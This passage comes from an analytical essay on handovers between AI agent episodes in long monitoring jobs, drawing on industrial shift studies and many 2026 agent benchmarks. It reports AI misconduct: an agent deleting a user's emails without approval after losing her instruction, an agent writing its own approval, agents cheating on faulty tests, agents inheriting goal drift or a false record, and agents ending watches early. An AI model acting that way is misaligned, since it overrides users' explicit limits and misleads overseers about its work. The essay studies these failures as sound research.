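| A later agent sees how much already exists and declares the project finished. | The feature list shows what does not yet pass. |
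| An agent marks a feature as complete without checking that it works for a user. | The agent tests the feature from start to finish. |
| An agent spends its session working out what its predecessors did. | The progress file, version history and start-up script tell it. |
| An agent builds on code that is already broken. | Each session starts with a basic test. |

In HSE's terms, the routine covers preparation and cross-checking but not the exchange, because the incoming agent can't question a predecessor whose session is over.

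Not all of the routine transfers to a standing watch, either. The feature list stops an agent from declaring success too early because unfinished items remain on it, but the work of watching a network is never finished. A watch would need a list of recurring duties and some way to check that each episode had carried them out.

### More text, more steps or more hours

If an AI watcher's performance does not decline during a long watch, its finite context window is the only technical reason to relieve it. A long job usually involves more text, more steps and more hours, so researchers have to separate their effects to find out which of them harms performance.

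Elapsed time should do the least harm. People become less alert just by staying awake, but the model behind an agent normally stays the same throughout a run. If it waits for an hour and no new text arrives, it has the same information and abilities as before. In *EdgeBench*, average scores kept rising over 12 hours, and over 72 hours in a smaller set of 18 tasks. However, *EdgeBench* plots each agent's best result so far, which cannot fall. The curves show that agents were still finding improvements late in the run, but not that their work was as reliable at the end as at the start.

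The evidence that more text does harm is stronger. Anthropic reports that all models recall less as the context window fills, though the decline is gentler in some. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, studied four large open models that answered difficult questions by searching the web or a fixed collection of documents. Long before the window was full, the models increasingly gave up or gave wrong answers that they marked as uncertain as the text grew. This often happened even on questions they usually got right.

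On the hardest set of questions, one model, GLM-4.7, gave up or answered uncertainly in 58.2% of its runs. Prompting it to continue only reduced this to 57.8%, whereas a telephone call had revived Mackworth's volunteers. Replacing GLM-4.7's history with a summary whenever the text reached 32,000 tokens cut the figure to 1.4% and raised its share of correct answers from 33.8% to 49.0%. The model also made more than twice as many searches and other tool calls, but 41.6% of its runs ended without any answer. The summary's main effect was to keep the agent working, which is valuable on a watch even when there is nothing yet to report.

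*EEGAgentBench* (2026) comes closer to a monitoring job. Its agents labelled sleep stages in recordings of brain activity. Of 29 models, 28 scored lower on recordings of at least 20 hours than on those under 8 hours, and the median score fell by 44%. Length may not explain the whole drop, because a 20-hour recording must include more of the waking day, which could also affect the score. On a separate task, GPT-5.6-sol missed the seizures in 49.3% of recordings that contained them and raised false alarms in 12.1% of those that contained none.

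In *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) use "fatigue" to describe a model's decline while it writes a single long text. Their index combines falling attention to the instructions, drift in the model's internal state, and next-word predictions that have become too certain or too uncertain. A higher index was associated with more repetition, and longer inputs brought on the decline sooner. They tested only small models, with up to 13 billion parameters. Even if larger models decline in the same way, a pause would not restore them as it restored Mackworth's volunteers, because the decline comes from the text.

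Studies of the number of steps are easy to misread. If an agent gets each step right with probability r, and every step must be right, it completes a job of H steps with probability

r<sup>H</sup>

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step completes a 100-step job only 37% of the time, even though its hundredth step is as reliable as its first. In the shift-length model, k is zero for such an agent, so replacing it with a fresh one would not help. The only reason to replace an agent partway through a job is that its error rate per step rises as it works.

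Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot*, gave nine models the same operations, such as updating account balances, in different forms to separate the effect of the number of steps from that of the text. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% when the models could see the full history, and by about 50% when the history was shortened. When the models got all the operations in a single message, the decline was about as steep as with the full history. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline and that shortening the context makes it worse.

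Accuracy per step also fell, from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Some of this fall must come from earlier mistakes rather than anything like fatigue, because a wrong balance makes later balances wrong too. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were also well behind the best of 2026, so their failure rates are weak evidence of what current agents can do.

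Mittal seems to disagree with Xia and colleagues about shortening the context, but their tasks differ. An agent that keeps accounts needs the earlier figures, while an agent searching the web accumulates dead ends it doesn't need. A watcher's history contains both kinds of information, so the watcher can discard thousands of normal readings but must keep the fact that a relief valve is missing.

Two other studies suggest that the kind of work matters as much as its length. In *ProgramDistill* (2026), agents had to make a series of interdependent software repairs. They did worse as the series grew longer, even among runs with similar amounts of text. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks, grouped by how long a person would need. Success fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest. On the study's own measure, scores fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering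 but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

A watch may be more like document processing, because an operator can misjudge one alarm and still judge the next correctly. But at Buncefield, one mistaken belief about the pipelines affected every later judgement.

### Agents on watch

Two benchmarks from 2026 test monitoring directly. In *SentinelBench*, Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues (2026) asked agents to watch simulated websites for events such as a new job advertisement or a share price reaching a certain level. In 20 of the 100 tasks the event never happened, and the agent succeeded only if it kept watching until the end.

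One version of the agent used a "sleep" command, which paused it for a set time before it looked again. Another used a "wait for" command, which ran a simple program to compare the page with its earlier state every second and consulted the model only when something changed. The researchers then stretched the tasks from 10 minutes to 40. These are the results for GPT-5.4:

| | Success, tasks of up to 10 minutes | Success, tasks of up to 40 minutes | Median cost per task, up to 40 minutes |
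|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 68% | 56% | $4.65 |
| Wait for | 75% | 69% | $0.48 |

Most failures in the longer "sleep" runs came from agents that stopped too early. In the 10-minute tasks, some agents ended the watch while correctly reporting that the event had not happened. They treated the watch as a question to answer once instead of continuing to check.

Both versions waited equally long, but performance fell less in the one that called the model less often. This fits the view that steps and text cause the decline rather than time, although with 100 tasks in each condition, chance could explain much of the difference. The result also suggests an alternative to relieving the agent, which is to have ordinary software keep watch and wake the agent only when something needs judgment.

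*ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested longer watches by replaying weeks of real news, market prices and social media posts on a simulated clock. In one arrangement, a continuing agent decided how long to sleep between checks. In another, the agent worked in bounded episodes, which started on a schedule it could change and ended when it had finished its work.

The scheduled episodes did better than the continuing agents at spotting news before the market reacted, and at two office jobs that used websites. On the office jobs, continuing agents sometimes skipped whole days. One, running on Claude Haiku, produced a daily digest properly for a week, was inactive for three weeks, and then tried to deliver the missing issues on the final day.

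Agents did worse at forecasting when their episodes were scheduled. They woke more often and kept moving their predictions closer to a definite yes or no, which left many of them confident and wrong. A schedule also didn't guarantee any work, since one agent woke each time and did nothing.

These results favour bounded episodes for routine duties, but the experiments did not test a relay in which each agent depends on a note. In most of the tasks, the agents seem to have kept up to 60,000 tokens of recent history from one waking to the next. Jin and colleagues also left out the most expensive models. Among the five best models on each task, the differences between repeated runs of the same model under the same arrangement were larger than any the researchers could attribute to the model or the arrangement alone.

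### Limits that change with the model

A limit on an episode can change how an agent works. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work too early as it neared the apparent end of its context window, a habit Anthropic calls "context anxiety". The emergency doctors in Chan's study also changed their behaviour near the end of a shift, but they did so because they wanted to go home on time.

Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* reports that starting a fresh agent with a structured handover solved the problem. Compaction did not, because the same agent carried on with a shortened history. With Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.5, the problem had largely disappeared and the fresh starts had become "dead weight", so Anthropic went back to one continuous session with automatic compaction. With Opus 4.6, it also stopped making the agent build one feature at a time.

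A limit on an AI episode may be out of date when the next AI model appears, whereas human shift limits can last for decades because people's need for sleep does not change. In the shift-length model, the best length is √(2h/k), so if a new AI model declines at a quarter of the old rate and the loss from each handover stays the same, the best episode becomes twice as long. A developer who keeps the old limit adds handovers that no longer improve performance.

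Drexler's argument does not depend on k. It would favour bounded tasks even for a model whose performance never declined, and it matters more for capable models, which could do more with any influence they accumulated. A developer who accepts it has a reason to keep episodes short even when doing so no longer improves performance, and to tolerate the losses at handover for the sake of safety.

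## What one AI episode fails to pass to the next

An AI agent that takes over a job may lack something important for three reasons. Its predecessor may have known a fact but left it out of the handover note. The user may have set a standing constraint that was lost when the agent shortened its history. Or the predecessor may have seen part of a pattern without working out what it meant, so it had no conclusion to write down.

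Each of these losses has a counterpart in the industrial accidents. The night shift on Piper Alpha was never told that a relief valve was missing, a known fact that implied a constraint against starting pump A. At Buncefield, no supervisor pieced together the pattern in the gauge's faults. Three studies from 2026 measure the losses in AI agents, and their results favour different remedies.

### The instruction that vanished from a summary

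In February 2026, an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw began deleting the email of Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta (Fortune, 2026). Yue had the agent running on a small desktop computer. Tom's Hardware reports that she had asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It started clearing the whole inbox instead. Yue told it twice to stop, then ran to the computer and shut it down. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that it deleted hundreds of emails.

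According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, Yue said the agent lost her instruction during context compaction. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the same routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox. If that inbox fit in the context window, the agent never had to compact anything, so testing there could not have exposed the fault.

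Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an open model, gpt-oss-120b, an inbox of 460 emails (about 157,000 tokens) and a similar request, including the words "don't act until I tell you to". Once the agent's history passed 100,000 tokens, the model compacted it using OpenClaw's summary prompt. A scripted user then told the agent to keep going, but never approved a deletion.

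No agent deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, agents deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. These included 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the instruction (37%) and 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%).

The sample is smaller than it looks because the researchers took only 20 runs as far as compaction, then continued each one five times with a slightly different user message each time. This produced 20 summaries, of which 5 kept the instruction, and the clean record before compaction also covers only 20 runs. At least six of those runs must have led to a deletion later, so the change is probably real, but 30% is a rough estimate.

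Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent wrote its own approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation while already calling the delete tool. Losing the instruction may not have been the only problem, because a summary could also change the task. In one example, the request for suggestions became a task to delete promotional emails and spam. An agent with that summary and a reminder to wait has conflicting accounts of what the user wants.

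### How often constraints survive

Wang and colleagues also ran a broader test with 15 constraints, such as keeping the user's phone number out of files or giving measurements in metric units. They inserted each constraint at the start of 50 long histories in each of three settings, shortened the histories using various methods, and used another model to judge whether the constraint was still there. The table shows the share of constraints that survived for some of the methods.

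| Method | Agents using tools | Web research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's summary prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's summary prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's summary prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's summary prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |
| Constraints kept in a separate list | 93.7% | 95.1% | 90.3% |

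Without the separate list, an average of 17% of constraints survived. This figure matches an equally weighted average of eight methods in three settings, with results ranging from 0% to 98%. The two methods that don't write a summary lost nearly every constraint. One keeps the last five turns, and the other deletes less informative words. GPT-5.4-mini, the only proprietary model in the test, kept about half on average, although it worked on longer histories and fewer cases.

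OpenClaw's prompt has a heading for constraints and preferences. Summaries written with it kept more constraints than those written with Anthropic's prompt in the tool and research histories, but fewer in the chats, each of which the researchers had assembled from more than a hundred conversations. The summary of a 100,000-token history was typically under 900 tokens, hardly longer than that of a 10,000-token history, so longer histories left less room for each detail.

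A small model builds the separate list by reading each user message and picking out instructions meant to last beyond the current request. The system adds the list after every summary, so compaction never rewrites it. Wang and colleagues offered an agent two responses to a new request, one of which broke the constraint. The agent chose the acceptable response in about 54% of cases with the summary alone and in 93% to 96% with the list.

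The list also did better than the full history. With no compaction, the agent chose the acceptable response in only 59% to 71% of cases, compared with 46% to 51% when nobody had given it the constraint. An instruction 100,000 tokens back is easy to overlook even when it is still in the text. The list probably helps as much by placing the instruction next to the new request as by preserving it.

Losing a constraint does not always matter. The researchers also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software projects. No method kept more than 28.6% of them, yet agents chose the acceptable response in 80% to 86% of cases. The figure was 80% even with the method that kept fewer than 1% of the constraints. Many of these constraints presumably required what a competent programmer would do anyway. An agent that loses an instruction to delete nothing is more likely to violate it, because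 deletion is the obvious next step once the agent has a list of unwanted emails.

These experiments involved a single compaction, mostly by open models, in finite jobs. The separate list also lost about 12% of the constraints on actions, the kind Yue had given. In the inbox experiment, the delete tool worked without checking for approval. Software that required the user's confirmation would have prevented every deletion, whatever the summary contained.

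### Facts that a successor has to rediscover

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, studied what happens when one agent takes over another's unfinished software repair. An agent running the open model Qwen3.6-27B started on each of 75 real problems that would take a person between 15 minutes and four hours. The researchers froze its work after its first change to the code, its first test result, and its first change following a failed test. Only 31 problems reached the last point, so there were 181 interruptions.

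A new agent then continued from the frozen code with one of four kinds of handover:

- the code alone;
- the complete log of what the previous agent had done and seen;
- a free-form summary of that log;
- a structured note, with headings such as files changed, latest test result, remaining uncertainty and recommended next action.

Each of three models served as the successor, for a total of 2,172 runs. The table shows the share of tasks solved, with the median number of events in brackets. An event is one action by the agent or one result from a tool.

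| Successor | Code alone | Complete log | Summary | Structured note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4% (99) | 52.5% (41) | 51.4% (53) | 50.8% (55) |
| Gemma | 42.5% (49) | 49.2% (21) | 44.2% (33) | 43.6% (39) |
| Devstral | 34.3% (175) | 49.2% (73) | 43.6% (123) | 44.8% (125) |

Giving the successor any account of the earlier work cut the number of events by 20% to 59% and the amount of text the successor had to process by 42% to 63%. The complete log made the successor's first prompt about nine times as long as a note did, but it still reduced the total text processed because the successor spent less time exploring.

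The gains in tasks solved were smaller and less consistent. The log helped all three models, while notes made a statistically significant difference only for Devstral. The calculations treat the 181 interruptions as independent, although they come from 75 tasks, so the published intervals understate the uncertainty.

Much of Devstral's gain from summaries came from leaving finished work alone. At 61 of the interruptions, the first agent had already solved the problem, although the successor did not necessarily know this. Devstral spoiled 14 of those solutions when given only the code, but only one when it had a summary. This difference accounts for 13 of the 17 extra tasks it solved with summaries. Among the 110 tasks that still needed work, summaries added only three solutions.

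Fixed headings had no consistent advantage over free-form summaries. In one case, the structured note left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the successor that received it failed, while those given the log or the summary succeeded. In another, only the successor with the structured note succeeded, because it identified the bug, the relevant test and the doubts about the existing fix. These are single runs, so luck may explain some of the differences. I-PASS had a similar weakness in hospitals, where its headings made handovers more complete but did not reliably reduce harm.

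This loss most resembles Piper Alpha, because the predecessor has the information and could pass it on in a sentence. But a successor coding agent can recover by reading the code and running the tests again, so an omission mostly causes extra work. The night shift on Piper Alpha could have gone up a floor and found the relief valve missing, but they had no reason to look. A watcher who was never told about a 3 a.m. alarm can't make it sound again. KC and Budathoki's results may therefore understate the harm a poor note would do on a watch.

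The study also covers only one change of agent per task, and each successor had the code itself to work from. Most combinations were tried only once, although three attempts at each of 40 interruptions gave similar savings. All the models were fairly small, with 24 to 31 billion parameters.

### A rule that takes several lives to learn

In both studies, the missing information was already in the history. Liu instead tested knowledge that agents had to work out for themselves, using 56 small text games with hidden rules. One game has two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and the screen doesn't explain how they work. Two of the lamps show the settings the dials need. One button starts a timed operation, and the other completes it, but only if the dials match and the player has made one further move.

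Each attempt, or life, earns up to five marks. The starting situation changes every time, so a list of the previous agent's moves doesn't help its successor, which needs a general rule. The rules fit in a 300-character note. One model reached the goal in 0.6% of lives without help and in 95.8% with a note written by the world's designer.

The table compares a single agent that remembers all eight lives with a relay of eight agents that play one life each. Scores are averages over lives five to eight.

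| Model | Single agent | Relay | Lives the single agent needed to match the relay's eighth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 4.57 | 4.12 | 4.0 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 4.41 | 3.77 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 3.07 | 2.40 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 2.52 | 1.94 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6-luna | 2.13 | 1.87 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-flash (31 worlds) | 2.22 | 1.79 | 3.0 |

For four of the six models, a relay did about as well after eight generations as a single agent did after four lives. The relays were still improving at the end, so on average they learned slowly rather than getting stuck.

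To find out where the loss arises, Liu ran two more kinds of relay. In one, each new agent received the full record of earlier lives and no note. In the other, each new agent still received only 300 characters, but the agent writing the note could read the full record first. Let M be the score of the single agent, F the score with the full record, C the score with notes written from the full record, and R the score of the ordinary relay. The loss then splits into three parts:

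M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

On the ten worlds where GPT-6.1-sol lost most, the scores were M = 4.24, F = 4.29, C = 3.47 and R = 1.65, which gives

2.59 = −0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82

A new agent given the full record did as well as the agent that had been present throughout, so changing the agent caused no loss. Compressing the full record once into 300 characters lowered the score by 0.82 marks. Writing each note from only the previous note and a single episode lowered it by another 1.82 marks, or 70% of the total loss.

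Liu chose these worlds because their losses were large, and some of those losses were probably bad luck that a second run would not repeat. Across all 56 worlds, GPT-6.1-sol lost 0.64 marks, and notes written from the full record recovered 0.39, or 61%. For the weaker GPT-5.6-terra, such notes recovered only 40% of the loss on its own ten worst worlds. A model also has to summarise a long record well to benefit from reading it.

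### Why better instructions did not help

The full record helps because some rules can only be found by comparing several lives. In the world with the dials, suppose one agent fails with a dial at 2 while a lamp is dim, and a later agent succeeds with the dial at 2 while the lamp is bright. The two results together suggest that the lamp indicates which setting works. But the earlier agent has no reason to think the lamp matters and leaves it out of its note, so the later agent can't compare the lamp's brightness in the two attempts.

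The notes fit this explanation. A fact recorded correctly in one of GPT-6.1-sol's notes was also correct in the next note 89% of the time, but a missing fact was added only 14% of the time. The relay lost 0.03 marks in worlds that the single agent solved within two lives, compared with 1.01 in worlds that took it more than four lives or that it never solved. A stronger model therefore learns easy worlds fast enough to pass on the answer, but still loses marks on harder worlds that weaker models could not learn at all.

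Liu also tried asking for better notes. When GPT-6.1-sol revised the inherited note instead of writing a new one, its score on the ten worlds rose only from 1.65 to 1.98. With a ledger of what it had confirmed, ruled out and left open, it scored 1.57. When the note could be 1,500 characters long, a request to mark verified rules and record unexplained observations gave 3.49, below the 3.83 from the plain request. Such instructions can help a writer organise the information it has, but can't restore observations from lives it never saw.

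Lengthening an ordinary note from 300 to 1,500 characters recovered 84% of GPT-6.1-sol's loss on those worlds, more than access to the full record did with a 300-character note. The full record helped GPT-6-astra more, and the two helped GPT-5.6-terra about equally. A longer note has room for observations that nobody can explain yet. Since 300 characters is about 50 words, and working agents usually leave much longer notes, the losses in a real relay may be smaller than Liu found.

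The worlds are also artificial and short. A writer can read the whole record of eight lives, but the record of a watch keeps growing. Liu does not claim that losses of this size would occur in real work.

### Chains of people

Liu modelled the relay on an experiment with people that had a more encouraging result. Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, organised 80 volunteers into ten chains of eight. Each volunteer played ten unfamiliar video games, with two lives in each, then left a message for the next player. The message box already contained the previous player's text, which the volunteer could keep, edit or delete. Each player's bonus depended partly on how well the next player did.

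Later players won more levels and needed fewer key presses to win them. Tessler and colleagues compared the chains with people who had played alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain reached the same level as the average individual after about the same number of lives, so by Liu's measure the human chains lost almost nothing.

This does not establish that people are better than AI agents at handing over. The volunteers had two lives instead of one, and their typical message grew from two sentences to six. The levels stayed the same from player to player, so a message could describe a route as well as a rule. In many games, the players could probably see what had killed them, which makes a rule easier to learn in one turn. Tessler and colleagues also found a strong correlation between the learning curves of chains and individuals (r = 0.87), but this mainly indicates that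 the same games were hard for both, which could be true even if the chains learned more slowly.

The shared message did make the chains robust, because players who did badly tended to change it less, so good advice often survived a poor player and the next player recovered. But revising the inherited text helped Liu's agents only slightly, so this habit alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Liu suggests having people play the 56 worlds, which would allow a direct comparison.

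### What no summary can keep

Most agents summarise their earlier summaries, even if a note written from the full record is better. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, attribute this to cost. In their example of a session with 800,000 tokens of history, writing a new 100,000-token summary from all of it costs $13 at Claude Fable 5's prices and takes about 26 minutes, so no agent could do this before every reply.

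A relay would only have to read the full record at each handover. For a 12-hour episode, this would take 26 minutes, about as long as the longest handovers in process plants. The reading time is therefore much less of an obstacle in a relay than in a continuous session, at least until the record exceeds the context window and the agent can no longer read it all at once.

Tirmazi and colleagues also prove a limit on what any summary can preserve, however capable the model. They describe compaction as a message of limited length from Alice, who has the whole history, to Bob. Bob must then use only that message to answer a question that Alice did not know in advance. The one-way communication complexity of the problem is the length of the shortest message that lets Bob answer accurately enough. The shortest adequate summary has exactly this length, because any way of writing and reading summaries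 is also a strategy for Alice and Bob, and vice versa.

Results about messages therefore apply to summaries. Suppose a watcher has seen N network addresses out of U possible ones, and must be able to say later whether any given address was among them. The summary has to be different for every possible set of N addresses, so the number of bits it needs is at least

N log₂(U/N)

For 1,000 addresses of 32 bits each, that is about 22,000 bits. A plain list takes 32,000, so even a perfect summary would save less than a third. If the watcher can tolerate wrongly recognising 1% of new addresses, a compact data structure called a Bloom filter needs only about 9,600 bits.

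Anthropic's compaction service fell far short of this efficiency. Tirmazi and colleagues gave it a list of 15,000 items and told it that the summary would only be used to answer questions about which items were on the list. Its answers were hardly better than guesses. This is a harsh test, because prose is a poor way to store a long list and a sensible agent would save it to a file. The proof also assumes that Bob has only the message, so its limit does not apply to an agent that can search the full record after a question arises, provided the agent realises that it needs to search.

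Training can improve a model's choice of what to keep. In *RECAP*, Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026) rewarded a small model for writing summaries that led it to act as it would have with its whole history. It scored 4.6 percentage points higher on web research and 4.3 points higher on software repair than when it was rewarded only for completing the task. But the comparison with the whole history stops at the next compaction, so the training doesn't directly reward keeping a warning that becomes relevant only later, which a watcher may need to pass on.

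### Many handovers in a row

None of the studies by Wang and colleagues, KC and Budathoki, and Liu tested a continuous watch. Their agents sorted an inbox, repaired programs and played eight rounds of a game. Only Liu's relays included more than one handover. Agents guarding a network in eight-hour shifts would go through about 1,100 handovers a year.

Small losses could add up over many handovers. If each rewriting independently keeps a constraint 98% of the time, the best result for any summary in Wang and colleagues' tests, the constraint will more likely than not be lost within 35 rewritings, or about 12 days at three a day. This estimate may be too pessimistic, since a constraint that has reached a short summary is easier to notice the next time. But Liu's agents started from short notes and still lost about one correct fact in nine at each step, though under a much tighter length limit.

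A separate list avoids this decay because each episode can copy it exactly instead of rewriting it. On a watch that lasts for months, somebody would also have to remove instructions that no longer apply, or the list would grow until an agent started to overlook items on it.

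## Whether the next AI episode corrects the last one or repeats its errors

A relay that loses information at each handover could still do well if each new episode caught the previous one's mistakes, as an incoming anaesthetist sometimes notices an empty vaporiser. In Liu's relays, the next writer corrected a false statement in a note only 16% to 20% of the time, though each writer had just one short game in which to discover that it was false.

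A successor might miss an error because it has the same weaknesses as its predecessor, or because the predecessor's record misleads it. A different model might help in the first case, and a shorter record in the second.

### Judging work from a new conversation

A model starting a new episode has no earlier decisions to defend, and this makes a measurable difference to its judgment. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the same actions in different settings. In a new conversation, a model rated a working software repair higher than a failing one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated a repair in the turn after writing it, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the repair in the same reply. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 just after leaking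 it.

The leniency came from where the work appeared in the conversation. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code barely changed its ratings. A successor built on the same model should therefore start without most of this bias if the software presents the predecessor's actions as material to examine rather than as the successor's own earlier turns.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found a similar gap in correcting errors, with models often leaving mistakes in their own output that they would fix if they came from a user. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that this blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced it by 89.3%, so a continuing agent might get much of the same benefit from a prompt to pause.

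Reviewing finished work in a new session seems to help only slightly. In *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), review in a new session scored 28.6%, against 24.6% in the session that produced the work, on a measure that combines finding real errors with avoiding false reports. *Cross-Context Review* (2026), which describes the method, claims that it beats a second review in the original session, but does not treat an advantage over a single review as established.

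A successor might also favour work in its own model's style, but the evidence is mixed. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), 8 of 20 models favoured their own output, 9 marked it down and 3 did neither. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known studies of such favouritism and attributed 89.6% of the measured effect to the judges' uncertainty.

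Developers can further help a successor by telling it to treat the handover as evidence to verify, as KC and Budathoki did. Every successor that got a handover in their study also got this instruction, so the study can't show whether it worked. Developers can also keep the outgoing episode available for questions, or run both episodes on the same events and compare their conclusions. Half an hour of overlap would add about 6% to the running time of an eight-hour episode, without requiring anyone to work late.

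### Errors that models share

An AI episode with no stake in its predecessor's mistake may still repeat it. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. The errors in two answers had a correlation of 0.906 when both came from the same model and 0.591 when they came from different models. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) likewise found that repeated judgements from one model were nearly identical.

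Different models also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models was worth about two independent judges. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and open ones that judged the same pairs of answers, against 0.42 between leading models from different companies.

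These correlations give a rough idea of q, the chance that a newcomer spots an existing error. Suppose that two watchers each miss a share p of errors, and that their misses have correlation ρ. Both then miss p² + ρp(1 − p) of all errors. Dividing by p gives the share of the first watcher's misses that the second also misses. The second watcher catches the rest:

q = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)

The table assumes that each watcher misses 30% of errors.

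| Pair of watchers | Correlation (ρ) | Share of the first watcher's misses that the second catches (q) |
|---|---|---|
| Watchers with unrelated errors | 0 | 70% |
| A leading model and an open model, as judges | 0.07 | 65% |
| Two human forecasters | 0.1 to 0.3 | 49% to 63% |
| Leading models from different companies, as judges | 0.42 | 41% |
| Two different small models, estimating quantities | 0.59 | 29% |
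| Forecasting models from different companies | 0.77 | 16% |
| The same small model twice, estimating quantities | 0.91 | 7% |

The rows come from different tasks, and some of the correlations concern the size of numerical errors instead of hits and misses, so the rows aren't a ranking. The calculation also assumes that both watchers have the same information, but a successor receives new readings, which may expose a mistake its predecessor could not have detected.

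Using a different model for the next episode should still help. Lu, Teehan and colleagues found in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) that models gained more when a model from a different family checked their answers than when they checked their own. The gain was smaller when the checker's answers were more similar to the solver's. More accurate models were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

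A model from a different company may still make the same errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), an auditor from another model family shared as many errors with the judge as one from the same family did. A developer would have to measure how often two models fail on the same cases before relying on one to correct the other.

### Errors that come with the record

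Reading about a mistake can make a model more likely to repeat it. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models problems along with an incorrect draft solution and told them to check the draft first. Accuracy typically fell by 10% to 20%, and labelling the draft as wrong did not remove the effect. In a number puzzle, the models' new solutions were similar in structure to the draft they were supposed to replace.

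Stronger models were better at resisting errors in a earlier draft. On four sets of competition problems, the effect of one bad draft on GPT-5's accuracy ranged from a gain of 1 percentage point to a loss of 6, while the small open model gpt-oss-20b lost 27 to 38 points. But *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) planted errors at different rates in models' histories and found that larger models were no less susceptible to them.

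An agent can also inherit a change of goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents to maximise profit in a simulated investment fund while other messages urged them to favour the environment. GPT-4o-mini gradually abandoned the profit goal, while the newer models kept to it for 30 steps. The researchers then gave the newer models GPT-4o-mini's history in their context windows and had them take over. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the profit goal on their own, now continued GPT-4o-mini's move away from it. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments.

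In another version of the simulation, several successors identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the unsuitable shares they had inherited, even though their instructions covered the whole budget. An incoming watcher could similarly make sound decisions about new events while leaving a predecessor's bad arrangement in place.

This evidence is narrow, since the main takeover test used the history of a single GPT-4o-mini run, and most models recovered much better in a simulated emergency department. But newer models have trouble with takeovers too. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested models taking over from a weaker one that had cheated on software tests or written a false record. To pass, the successor had to repair the work and report it honestly. The pass rate for leading models fell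 from 97% to 81%, with scores ranging from 98% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Claude Opus 5.5.

### How a cheat spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test how agents respond to a teammate's cheating. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test, and agents could report the fault. In the team experiments, agents could open a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

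When gpt-5.6-luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat raised the rate for gpt-5.6-terra from 17% to 58%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

Rejecting the cheat gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record also cheated. The next agent can still learn how to do something from a log that marks it as wrong.

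These teammates worked on the same problem and saw one another's code, whereas a relay has one agent at a time. Two of Vaid's experiments come closer to a relay. In the first, agents that had seen an accepted cheat got a new problem in the same conversation, with no submissions on file. 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen a cheat. In the second, a fresh agent got the new problem with only the first agent's notes. The cheating rate was 39% when the first agent had seen a cheat and 32% when it had not. With 168 agents in each group, chance could explain that gap.

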